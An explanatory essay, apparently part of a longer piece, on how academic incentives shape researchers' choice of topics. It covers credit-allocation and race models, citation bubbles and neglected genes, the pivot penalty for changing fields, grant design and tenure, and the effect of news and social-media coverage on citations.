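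In this model, the best possible assignment of *n* equally able researchers is worth at most 2 − 1/*n* times what they achieve by choosing selfishly. This limit is 1.5 for two researchers, and the ratio in the example is 1.4. The limit stays below 2 even in a large field, so selfish choices always deliver more than half the value of the best assignment.

In this example, the field can solve the problem by giving B more credit than its importance warrants. If B earns a credit of 6, one of the researchers will leave A, because 6 is more than 5. The other will stay, since she now has A to herself, and society gets the full 14. Credit that is out of proportion to importance can therefore produce a better result than accurate credit.

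Unfair sharing of credit can help too. Suppose one of the researchers is famous, so when both work on A, readers give her 7 of the 10 units of credit and her colleague 3. The colleague will do better on B, even at its honest credit of 4. Merton observed that famous scientists get more than their share of credit. This is unjust to the colleague, but it can also move less famous people out of crowded topics and into ones where they are more useful.

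Kleinberg and Oren also asked why some academic communities put so much weight on highly technical problems. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), their answer was that a community may have to over-reward its key challenges to get them solved. For example, suppose two researchers can choose between an easy project worth 4, which is certain to succeed, and a difficult one worth 10, at which each has a 15 percent chance. If both choose the easy project, they split the credit and get 2 each. Trying the difficult project alone is worth only 1.5 on average, so neither tries it. Society then gets 4, when it would get 5.5 on average if each took a different project. If the field credits the difficult project at 14, trying it alone is worth 2.1 on average, and one of them will switch.

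Rasmusen asked why editors reward difficulty for its own sake, and this model offers a better justification than fear of blame. But the justification holds only if editors give roughly the right amount of extra credit. In the first example, any credit for B between 5 and 20 leads the researchers to split between the projects. Above 20, both choose B and society gets only 4. A field would need to know the value of each project to stay within that range, and nobody in academia sets credit centrally. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) reports that Kleinberg and Oren also found common cases in which no adjustment of credit is flexible enough to produce the best result.

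### The race for a big problem

Bergstrom and colleagues built on this model but allowed researchers to stay out. They study a race to solve a problem that everyone agrees is important, such as the cause of a new epidemic. To enter, a researcher pays a fixed cost for equipment and learning new techniques, and she sets aside her ordinary work until somebody wins. Researchers differ in "scientific capital", which includes money, equipment, staff and skill. Each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of all the capital in the race. If *V* is the prize, *C* is the ordinary work that all the entrants together expect to give up, and *F* is the fixed cost, a researcher with a share *s* of the capital can expect

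*s*(*V* − *C*) − *F*.

Bergstrom and colleagues give the example of a race to decode symbols from an Australian cave. Alice, a renowned scholar, has a capital of 10, Bob, in mid-career, has 5, and Carol, who has just started, has 4. The prize is 20, or 15 after subtracting the value of the work given up, and entering costs 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice has two-thirds of their combined capital and expects to gain 6, while Bob expects to gain 1. If Carol joined them, her 4/19 share of the capital would be worth about 3.2, less than the entry cost, so she stays out. It would also be stable for Alice and Carol to enter and Bob to stay out, but Bob would lose less by mistakenly joining them than Carol would by mistakenly joining Alice and Bob. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that those who enter will generally be the researchers with the most capital.

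They may still be too many or too few. If the model's unit of time is a year, Alice would need an expected six months alone, or four with Bob also working on the problem. Bob has a one in three chance of winning the whole prize, but he brings the solution forward by only two months. Society can wait two months for a translation of some Palaeolithic symbols, so he might do more good at his usual work. In an epidemic, two months could save many lives. It might then be best for Carol to enter as well, even though she would bring the solution forward by less than a month, but the prize gives her no reason to.

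Researchers can also leave a problem half-solved. In another of their examples, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, study how a disease of songbirds began to infect ducks and geese. They must first find the mutation responsible, which brings a lot of credit, and then work out how it acts, which brings half as much and takes more capital to start. If researchers publish each result as they find it, both look for the mutation, but only Daniela, who has more capital, goes on to study how it acts. If only a complete solution counted, Elton would have to work on both steps to get any credit. By the model's formulas, the expected time to a full solution would then fall from about 2.4 years to 2.3.

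That advantage is slim and depends on the numbers chosen. Bergstrom and colleagues claim only that sharing partial results does not always speed up research, contrary to what economists of science commonly assume. The example does suggest one way that part of an important topic could become neglected. Researchers may take the credit for the easier parts and leave when the remaining work seems to require too much effort for the credit it would bring.

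### Citations as insurance

The losers of such a race get nothing, but in most academic work, a paper on a popular topic collects citations even if someone else makes the main discovery or the topic turns out to be a dead end. In *Academic Bubbles*, presented at a meeting of the US National Bureau of Economic Research in July 2026, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero argue that many academics might not do research at all without this steady supply of citations. It also keeps academics working on a topic after the evidence has turned against it.

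In the model by Lowery and colleagues, researchers can work on a field's current topic or search for a new one. A topic is either significant or not, and nobody can be sure which until it matures. A significant topic then makes society more productive, while an insignificant one makes it less productive because people have misdirected their effort. Before a topic matures, everyone can see a rough signal of its prospects, and bad news may suddenly turn a promising topic into what Lowery and colleagues call a speculative one.

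Suppose a significant topic is worth +1 to society and an insignificant one −1. A topic with a 70 percent chance of being significant is then worth +0.4 on average. If bad news cuts the chance to 30 percent, the topic is worth −0.4, and everyone should drop it and look for another. But looking for a new topic brings no citations, while every further paper on the old one does. If careers depend heavily enough on citations, everyone stays on the old topic until it matures. Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble. If citations didn't affect careers, the researchers in their model would always leave the topic after the bad news.

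The model describes an extreme case, and real researchers can be quicker to abandon a topic. Research on cardiac stem cells grew quickly because of some early findings, then shrank sharply when other laboratories could not replicate them. Data are needed to establish how long researchers stay in a field after bad news.

Lowery and colleagues think that paying researchers only for topics that prove significant could be worse than rewarding citations, because universities can't see how hard a researcher works. A researcher might spend ten years on a promising topic and get nothing because it turned out not to matter. She would also be tempted to let her colleagues do the work, since a topic matures through everyone's efforts. Some people would give up research, and if enough of them expected the others to give up, possibly nobody would do any.

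Citations insure researchers against bad luck, because they arrive every year whether or not the topic matters in the end. They also discourage researchers from leaving the work to others, because they go to the person who wrote the paper. But they reward speculative topics as much as promising ones. When research takes a lot of effort, or when everybody might stop doing it, Lowery and colleagues find that the best available contract may reward all research, because otherwise society would not get the promising research either. Prizes for major discoveries would encourage exploration, but they would also concentrate the risk.

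This conclusion depends on which contracts are available. In the model, pay can depend on a researcher's standing and on the eventual value of the research, rising linearly with each, but it does not fall for papers written after the bad news. A funder who followed a field closely could refuse to renew grants for a topic that had become speculative and offer its researchers a year's salary to look for another. That would keep most of the insurance and weaken the incentive to stay, though the funder would need to be good at recognising bad news.

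### A test on 857,025 papers

Crowded topics may be crowded because they are important. To test whether crowding itself brings papers more citations, Lowery and colleagues needed topics with clear boundaries and a measure of importance independent of popularity. They chose human genes and collected 857,025 papers on them published between 1980 and 2018.

They measured a gene's importance by the number of diseases linked to it in genome-wide association studies. These studies search the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease, so the results don't depend on which genes researchers already found interesting. By this measure, many genes that matter for disease have attracted little research. Only 23 percent of the papers were about understudied genes, meaning those with fewer earlier publications than the median gene.

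Papers on understudied genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on better-studied ones, after accounting for the gene's importance, the type of disease, the journal and year, and the researcher who led the work. That is about 7 percent of the average paper's 2.85 citations a year. A researcher with 30 such papers would receive six fewer citations a year. This seems a modest reason to avoid a topic, although it could matter when hiring committees compare otherwise similar candidates.

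Genes might also differ in ways that the disease studies miss. Lowery and colleagues therefore looked for something that leads researchers to study a gene more without making the gene more important, which economists call an instrument. They used whether a human gene has a counterpart in the mouse, because researchers can experiment more easily on genes that do and so tend to study them more. If papers on these genes also get more citations, and the mouse counterpart affects citations only through crowding, then crowding must cause the extra citations.

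This method gave a penalty of between 6.9 and 11.0 citations for understudied genes, which is too large to take literally, since the average paper gets fewer than three citations a year. A mouse counterpart lowers the chance that a paper's gene is understudied by only about 1.4 percentage points, and is associated with roughly 0.1 to 0.16 extra citations. The method attributes all of those extra citations to that small change in crowding, so it multiplies them by about 70. If researchers cite papers with mouse experiments slightly more for any other reason, the method multiplies that difference too. The mouse evidence supports the direction of the effect, but 0.2 is a much more believable estimate of its size.

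The model also predicts that researchers who worry less about their careers will crowd less onto popular topics. Lowery and colleagues found that senior researchers worked on less crowded genes, as did scientists employed in the laboratories of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Researchers outside the top ten universities showed signs of the same pattern. The result for senior researchers fits the finding that academics tend to take up new topics after tenure, but senior researchers may also know more about the less popular genes.

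A popular gene is a safe choice for a beginner because everyone who writes about it gets a small reward. This is consistent with the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, which describes a race with one winner. In that model, the strongest researchers rush towards big problems, while beginners stay out because they would probably lose.

Papers on heavily studied genes received more citations from clinical studies but fewer from companies' patents. The clinical citations suggest that academic fashions influence which treatments doctors test. Companies may be less influenced by a topic's popularity because they risk their own money. However, patent citations are rare in these data, at about one per thousand papers a year.

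### Where the ignored genes drop out

Researchers had noticed that work was concentrated on a few genes long before anyone modelled this as a bubble. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the 16 percent of genes scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Researchers do favour important genes, but by much more than the difference in importance would justify. The most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show signs of importance, such as links to disease, but received about 13 times as much attention.

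Stoeger and colleagues also found that they could predict fairly well how many papers a gene would have from 15 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and how much of its product the body makes, without using any data on citations or careers. These features affected how easily scientists could study a gene with older methods. Adding the number of papers on the gene's counterparts in other species raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers to 0.87. Much of today's crowding may therefore have begun with a sensible preference for genes that scientists could study in the laboratories of the 1980s.

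Grants for new ideas do not seem to correct this. The NIH funds exploratory and innovative research through grants, some of which don't require preliminary data. The papers from these grants were as concentrated as the rest of the literature, with 5 percent of genes accounting for half of the publications. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the rate they observed, scientists would need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently. They also warned that working on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at greater risk.

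Later work by some of the same researchers casts doubt on part of that warning. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that since 2001, papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones. At times, papers on the least popular genes were three or four times more likely to be among the most cited.

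That is the opposite of the penalty in *Academic Bubbles*, probably because the studies make different comparisons. Richardson and colleagues looked at papers that name a single gene and asked whether citations rise or fall with the gene's popularity. Lowery and colleagues compared papers in the same journal, led by the same person. Suppose papers on obscure genes are hard to publish unless they report something striking, in which case they appear in good journals. Those papers would collect many citations overall but could still get fewer than papers on famous genes in the same journals. A researcher would then be wrong to expect few citations for a paper on an obscure gene, but she might be right to expect more trouble publishing it. Neither study can show whether she is right about that, because both include only published papers.

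Richardson and colleagues also traced where understudied genes drop out. Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, and understudied genes turn up in the results frequently. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed their activity in at least one experiment. As a group, these genes were no better studied than human genes in general. Only 161 of them appeared in the studies' titles and abstracts, and these were much better studied than the rest. Researchers who cited the 148 studies in later papers mostly focused on well-studied genes too.

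Researchers do most of the selection while writing up their results, before any editor or referee has seen them. They have to choose a few genes out of thousands, and may choose the ones they can say something about. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 possible reasons and found that 33 were associated with a gene's chance of being named. Among the best predictors were the number of earlier papers on the gene and whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid (a ready-made piece of DNA for experiments) for it. For studies of this kind, they found no clear gain or loss in citations from naming an understudied gene, so authors had no particular reason to change their habits.

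The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually strong reason to change topics. The disease was new, and genome-wide studies quickly identified human genes that might affect it. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that scientists largely ignored these genes unless they had already been studied more than other genes before the pandemic. This suggests that urgency alone doesn't move researchers far from familiar topics, though the study came too early to show which genes mattered or whether researchers took up the neglected ones later.

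Together, the gene studies support a weaker version of the bubble explanation. Citations may give researchers a small reason to keep studying popular genes, but the accumulated tools, data and earlier papers on those genes seem to give them a larger one. That reason would remain even if hiring committees stopped counting citations.

### AI tools and well-supplied topics

AI may draw more researchers to topics that already have plenty of data. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Evans and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a nearly 5 percent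 narrower range of topics.

Successful scientists with large budgets may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools probably explain only part of the career success of those who use them. The narrowing is easier to explain, because many of the tools in the study learn from large datasets and are easiest to use on questions where someone has already collected the data. Each scientist gains by moving towards such questions and does not personally suffer from the neglect of the questions left behind. This is the same problem as in Kleinberg and Oren's example, where both researchers choose project A.

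Newer AI models might work differently, because they can handle the messy evidence that Kiesling has in mind. A model could also search the thousands of genes in an experiment's results and suggest which unfamiliar ones deserve a closer look. Richardson and colleagues built a simpler tool for this purpose, which helps scientists search their lists of results for understudied genes that suit their laboratory's methods. A general AI model trained on published papers has a harder task, because those papers contain a great deal about the genes that were already popular in 1991 and very little about the others.

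## What does it cost a researcher to take up a new or risky topic?

Someone who leaves a well-studied gene for an obscure one gives up the tools, data and earlier papers that made the old gene convenient. That loss is part of her switching cost, the time, output and standing she loses by changing topics. She may also be taking more of a risk, since nobody knows whether the new topic will yield anything. Switching cost and risk don't always go together. Ines, the hydrologist, would need two years to prepare for the unmeasured rivers even if she were certain to succeed there, while a chemist can try a risky idea in a field she has known for twenty years.

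Both costs are hard to measure because researchers who switch topics differ from those who stay. Some switch because they have run out of ideas, and others because they are successful enough to experiment. If the first group publishes less after switching, the switch may not be the cause. An ideal study would make randomly chosen researchers change topics, but few academics would agree to take part.

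### Rare links between chemicals

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied how often scientists take risks in biomedical chemistry. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts published between 1934 and 2008. Each point is a chemical, and a line joins any two chemicals that have appeared in the same article. A new article can repeat a known link, add a new link between two known chemicals, or "jump" by introducing a chemical new to the network.

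From 1983 to 2008, 86 percent of the links in published articles were repeats, 12 percent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 2 percent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the ratio of unexplored links to known ones rose from 22 to one in 1983 to 188 to one in 2008. Many of the unexplored links can be ruled out without an experiment, but Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were still passing up good opportunities.

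Published articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with at least one new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. But failed projects produce no articles, so Foster and colleagues could only calculate how often novel work would have to succeed to be worthwhile. For a researcher who wants as many citations as possible, a project that introduces a new chemical breaks even if its chance of success is 8.38/12.90, or 65 percent, of the chance for a repeat project. For example, if nine in ten repeat projects lead to an article, about 58 percent of projects with a new chemical would have to.

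Foster and colleagues think that jumps probably fail more often than the break-even rate, so the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk. That is a plausible judgement, but not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that all projects take the same time and resources. A chemist who can see after a month that her wild idea isn't working has lost only a month, so she could fail more often and still break even.

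Foster and colleagues suggest that the researchers who take the risk anyway are hoping for fame. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. However, prize winners may be better chemists with larger laboratories, for whom introducing a new chemical is less risky. The study compares articles and does not follow the same people under different incentives, so it can't show whether the hope of a prize led anyone to take more risks.

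### Switching early and switching late

Physicists who switch topics often early in their careers tend to publish less. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each in the journals of the American Physical Society. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared at least one reference, and treated each tightly linked group of papers as a topic. They calculated how often a physicist's next paper was on a different topic from the last.

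The most productive tenth of these physicists switched topics less than average during the first twelve years of their careers and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers may look less like leaders of any particular field, so other physicists cite them less.

Zeng and colleagues' measure of switching doesn't distinguish moving to a new topic from alternating between several. Suppose one physicist writes four papers on magnets and then four on lasers, while another writes four on each but alternates between them. The first switches once in seven opportunities and the second switches every time. Zeng and colleagues found that more recent physicists work on about as many topics as their predecessors but switch between them more often. The lower output of young switchers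 may therefore come partly from dividing their attention.

These are also only correlations. A professor with a large group can run several topics at once, so late in a career, high output may lead to switching rather than result from it. Everyone in the main sample had published at least 50 papers, so it leaves out any physicist who changed topics in her third year, published little and left the field. The results were similar for physicists with at least 20 papers, but they too had stayed long enough to publish that many.

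### The pivot penalty

In 2025, Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature*, covering 26 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. They measured how far each paper departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that the old and new papers cited. They called the loss of impact from changing direction the "pivot penalty". As Musser (2026) reports in *Risky Business*, just over 7 percent of papers by researchers established in a field were among the 5 percent most cited, compared with 2 percent of papers by newcomers. The further a researcher moved, the worse her paper did, and the penalty has grown over the decades.

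Findings by Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the penalty for newcomers to a field comes from the difficulty of learning a new subject, and not from hostility to unknown researchers. Young scientists, who have little reputation to lose in their old field, faced the same penalty as older ones. Newcomers' papers also cited unusual combinations of sources and engaged less with what the field already knew.

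Researchers whose old topics have become less productive may be more likely to switch, and their papers might have done badly anyway. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a better test, because it gave many scientists a reason to switch that was unrelated to how their earlier work was going. Those who switched also suffered the penalty. But scientists could still choose whether to switch, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of switching from differences between those who switch and those who don't.

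A referee's report on the research, *Evaluation 1 of “Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology”* (2025), praises its data but lists several concerns. One is that the benefits of moving may take time to appear. Another is that the research measures a move by the journals a researcher cites instead of by field. A biologist who publishes in general journals could change topics completely and still cite mostly the same journals, while a colleague might appear to move only because a new journal has become popular.

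Timing may help to explain a contrary result. *Become a better you* (2021) compares scientists' early papers with their late ones and finds that those who had changed topic the most were the most likely to have increased their average citations. The paper considers whether they had simply moved to fashionable fields where everyone gets more citations, but the pattern held in all the cases it examined. Many of these scientists may have had years to learn the new subject by the time of their late papers. For an assistant professor, the benefit may come only after the tenure decision. It is also possible that those whose early papers did badly had more reason to leave and more room to improve.

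### Barriers at the door

Switching fields can hurt even people who have no career to disrupt. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applications to doctoral programmes and finds that applicants from another discipline are at a disadvantage. These applicants haven't yet built up the expertise and contacts that an established scientist loses by moving, so their disadvantage must have another source, such as a lack of training in the new field or doubts about whether they would fit in.

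The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field. The letter might reassure an admissions committee, but these applicants have probably also worked with the writer and may be better prepared. Among those who enrolled, students from other disciplines were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful research. The committees' doubts may therefore have been partly justified, although students might also leave because they receive less support in an unfamiliar department.

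Part of the difficulty of entering a new field seems to come from the people already in it. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018), a collection of short articles in *Science* about how research works, reports that when a star scientist dies, researchers who had not been active in the star's field begin to publish more in it, and their papers are especially likely to be highly cited. Since newcomers don't choose when a star dies, this is good evidence that something about the star's presence had kept them out. But perhaps only outsiders with a very good idea decide to enter, so their success doesn't mean that an average outsider would do well.

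### The price of a change of direction

If a researcher loses time and citations by changing topic, a funder can try to compensate her. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this would take, based on the behaviour of scientists who apply to the NIH. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the NIH also issues calls for research on particular subjects, such as childhood brain tumours, and sets aside money for them. According to a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, one purpose of these calls is to open up relatively neglected fields.

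Myers first needed to measure how far each scientist would have to move to answer a call. An algorithm compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications and gave every topic in a document a weight. This weight rises with how often the document mentions the topic and falls with how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. According to the appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, the similarity of documents *a* and *b* is

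Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ⱼₐ *w*ⱼᵦ,

where *w*ⱼₐ and *w*ⱼᵦ are the weights of topic *j* in the two documents and the sum runs over all topics. Each weight contains the factor 1/√*f*ⱼ, where *f*ⱼ is how frequently the topic occurs. If the call and the scientist's papers both mention a topic that is 100 times rarer than another, it therefore adds 100 times as much to their similarity, other things being equal. Two documents that mention "cells" may have little in common, but two that mention the Zika virus probably do.

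Myers then compared how scientists respond to the money a call offers with how they respond to its similarity to their own work. In the same way, one could estimate what people would pay for a shorter commute from the extra rent they accept to live near the office. If scientists ignore a generous call far from their work but apply to a smaller one close to it, staying close must be worth a lot to them. Myers also allowed for the number of rivals each applicant would expect, since generous calls attract more.

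How closely scientists matched a funding call mattered much more than money in their decisions to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on the decision as being at the 80th percentile. Myers's (2019) summary for a general audience, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funds to change direction by 30 percent, a size of change that is common in the data. The calls in the study offered about $2–3 million each, for all winners together. If 25 equally good scientists competed for $2.5 million, each could expect only $100,000.

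A 30 percent change is also smaller than it may sound. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project would be a trial of a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the virologist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to prefer the DNA vaccine project to the dengue trial. A physicist who wanted to study vaccines would be making a much larger change than either of these.

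The $4 million is research money, most of which the scientist would have to spend on the new project, so it is not what she would ask for as a personal payment. It also reflects several different reasons not to switch. She may need equipment, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000. She may lack the training, or she may just like her present subject. Someone who keeps studying dengue because she enjoys it isn't responding to academic incentives, but the method can't distinguish her from someone who fears for her career.

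Myers has stronger evidence on how winning the money affects scientists. Some applicants with equally good proposals had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. By comparing them, Myers could separate the effect of the grant from the kind of scientist who applies for it. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

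Even so, Myers estimates that these calls attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than make up for the cost of redirecting them. But Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory. Ines would have to promise a funder results about unmeasured rivers, though she first needs two years to learn how to study them.

### Once the job is safe

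Tenure removes one reason not to change topics, because a few bad years can no longer end a career. Most of the academics whom Tripodi and colleagues followed took up new topics after tenure. Their output usually stayed near its peak in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. Papers on old topics declined in every discipline, so the laboratory scientists stayed productive by publishing on new ones.

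After tenure, papers on new topics were more likely to be among the most cited than papers that continued old ones, although neither did as well as the best work from before tenure. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty. An established topic may eventually run out of good questions, and an academic who has reached that point loses less by moving. The comparison also covers only the roughly 5,000 academics who published on a new topic, so it leaves out anyone who spent five years trying to start one and produced nothing.

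Tripodi and colleagues found that output followed the same pattern around tenure for academics who got it six years after their doctorate as for those who waited fourteen, so age is unlikely to explain the break. But universities grant tenure to people who have recently done well, so some of the peak just before tenure may reflect whom they chose and when. People who enter the tenure track may also already differ from other researchers, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of tenure.

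### Funding people for longer

Tenure protects a researcher's salary but doesn't pay for her laboratory. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. He got the grant, ignored their advice to drop the third project and spent nearly all his effort on it. When he applied for a renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel prize in medicine.

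*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and its renewal depends heavily on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, chose people and let them work on what they liked. It appointed them for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and judged them leniently at the first review. Anyone it dropped received two more years of money while looking for other support. Biologists submitted only their five best papers for renewal, so publishing more than five did little to help them get renewed.

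In theory, this arrangement should encourage exploration. Manso had shown in an earlier model that the best way to get people to try new approaches is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. Someone who expects to lose her grant after one bad result will repeat what worked last time. But if nobody rewarded success, she might not try very hard.

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and had similar records. The HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers overall, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published 35 percent more "flops", papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited work from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the HHMI scientists were taking more risks.

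The increase in flops is weaker evidence of exploration than it seems. If a scientist publishes 39 percent more papers and 35 percent more flops, flops make up about the same share of her work as before. The share of top papers rose by roughly 40 percent, but this might come from bolder choices, more money or better colleagues. The topics provide more direct evidence of exploration, because HHMI scientists used newer keywords than the comparison group and changed their keywords more after their appointment.

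HHMI did not appoint people at random, and Azoulay and colleagues had no natural experiment to use instead, so they matched scientists on every observable factor that seemed to influence appointments. But if HHMI was good at spotting people who were about to do something bold, those people might have done it on an NIH grant anyway, as Capecchi did. An appointment also brought prestige, which may itself attract citations.

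Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, avoided this difficulty by asking professors at major US research universities about an imaginary grant. They randomly varied its value and length, so the professors who saw a long grant were no bolder to begin with than those who saw a short one. A longer grant made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Ines may lose her job at the end of her sixth year, so money for a seventh is of little use to her.

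Making a grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer changed the probability that a professor would choose a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 of a grant for one more year to spend it. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what the winners do. Professors may use a real grant differently from how they say they would use an imaginary one, and HHMI changed much more than the length of its funding. Still, this experiment, which separates incentives from selection, found much smaller effects than the HHMI comparison might suggest.

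### Failure looks like idleness

Funders often say they want risky research. Carl Bergstrom, one of the biologists who modelled the race for big problems, told Musser that researchers blame funding agencies for not supporting it, while agencies blame researchers for not proposing it. He also recalled a European Research Council document about a programme for high-risk research, in which the council boasted that 80 percent of the projects had produced major advances, a success rate too high for the projects to have been very risky.

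Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that researchers would avoid risk even if they set the rewards themselves. Like *Academic Bubbles*, their model starts from the fact that the people who decide a researcher's career can see what she has published but not how hard she has worked. If she has published nothing, she may have attempted something difficult and been unlucky, or she may have done little work. A field that wants its members to work must therefore reward success more than failure, and this makes risky projects unattractive.

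Suppose everyone in a field can choose between two projects. The safe one succeeds nine times in ten and is worth 10, so it produces 9 on average. The risky one succeeds four times in ten and is worth 30, so it produces 12 on average. Anyone who doesn't work produces nothing. Society pays the field what its research is worth, and the field divides the money among its members. Each member's satisfaction is the square root of their pay, minus 2 if they work, so each extra unit of pay adds less satisfaction than the one before.

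If the field could see who was working, it would ask everyone to take the risky project and pay them 12 each, whether or not they succeeded. Each would have a satisfaction of √12 − 2, or about 1.5, compared with √9 − 2, or 1, from the safe project. Everyone would prefer the risky project, which would also be better for society.

When effort can't be observed, however, members would all stop working if everyone were paid the same. To make the risky project worth the effort, the field has to pay about 29.7 for a success and 0.2 for a failure, which leaves members with an average satisfaction of 0.45. For the safe project, payments of 9.9 and 0.9 are enough, and average satisfaction is 0.92. Members who could vote on their own rewards would choose the safe project's scheme, although their field would produce a quarter less.

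A planner who cared mostly about progress would impose the first scheme. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that this would speed up science but leave scientists worse off, so a profession that largely governs itself won't adopt it. A field may therefore play safe because its editors and committees are enforcing rules that suit nearly everyone in it, not because they are timid or foolish. Bergstrom told Musser that scientists might take more risks if they billed by the hour, as lawyers do, but that he wouldn't want anyone checking his own hours.

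The model assumes that all scientists are alike, so its result can't come from cautious people choosing academic careers. This shows that incentives alone could explain caution, but not how much of the caution in real science they do explain. The model also gives each scientist only one project. Someone with ten independent projects like the risky one above would have a 99.4 percent chance that at least one succeeded. If all ten failed, her colleagues could reasonably suspect that she hadn't been working. The head of a large laboratory can therefore take risks that would be reckless for a postdoc working alone.

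Extreme competition could instead encourage researchers to take risks. Bergstrom used to advise graduate students to play safe, until one replied that the academic job market was so bad that he might as well gamble. If Ines's department demanded ten papers instead of six, she would have only an 11 percent chance of getting tenure by studying the measured rivers, because all ten papers she could write in five years would have to be published. If one famous discovery would also get her tenure, a project with a 15 percent chance of producing one would be the safer choice.

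## Why are some topics hard to publicise?

A researcher whose risky project succeeds still needs other people to hear about it. Journalists may ignore her result, and she may choose not to publicise it because some subjects bring researchers more attention than they want.

### The newspaper strike

Papers that appear in the news collect more citations than other papers, but journalists may pick papers that would have been cited more anyway. According to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), the most-cited tenth of papers appears in mainstream news 3.8 times as often as its share of all papers would predict.

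The sociologist David Phillips used a 1978 strike at the *New York Times* to separate the two explanations. For three months the newspaper produced a reduced edition for the record but did not sell it. Its journalists kept choosing articles to cover from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a leading medical journal, but the public never saw the coverage.

Phillips first looked at 1979, when the newspaper was on sale again. His university, UCSD (1991), announced that the articles the *Times* covered that year had received 73 percent more citations in the following year than similar articles in the same issues of the journal. They stayed ahead for all ten years he checked. Articles that journalists picked during the strike had no such advantage, so Phillips concluded that the coverage itself had caused the extra citations.

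Three months of one journal provided few articles to compare, so Phillips could easily have missed a real difference. *How open science helps researchers succeed* calls his study small and the evidence for an effect of news coverage tentative. Doctors in 1979 also couldn't search for papers online, so a newspaper may have done more to bring an article to their notice than it would today.

Later researchers have run experiments, mostly with social media. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), 11 scientists with large Twitter followings, tweeted about papers from their own accounts. For each test they took five new papers from one journal and tweeted about one, chosen at random. In the five journals that supplied data, people downloaded the tweeted papers nearly four times as often as the others on the day of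 the tweet. Three years later, the 110 tweeted papers had 7 percent more citations in one database and 12 percent more in another, differences small enough to be due to chance. The average tweet had sent only 18 people to the paper. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the papers that a journal promoted on its own account had slightly fewer citations after two years than those it didn't promote, though this difference could also be due to chance.

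Branch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of press coverage. The headache journal *Cephalalgia* promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics and posts on several websites, and compared them with 24 others. After two years, the promoted papers had 11 to 19 percent more citations, depending on the database, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three databases.

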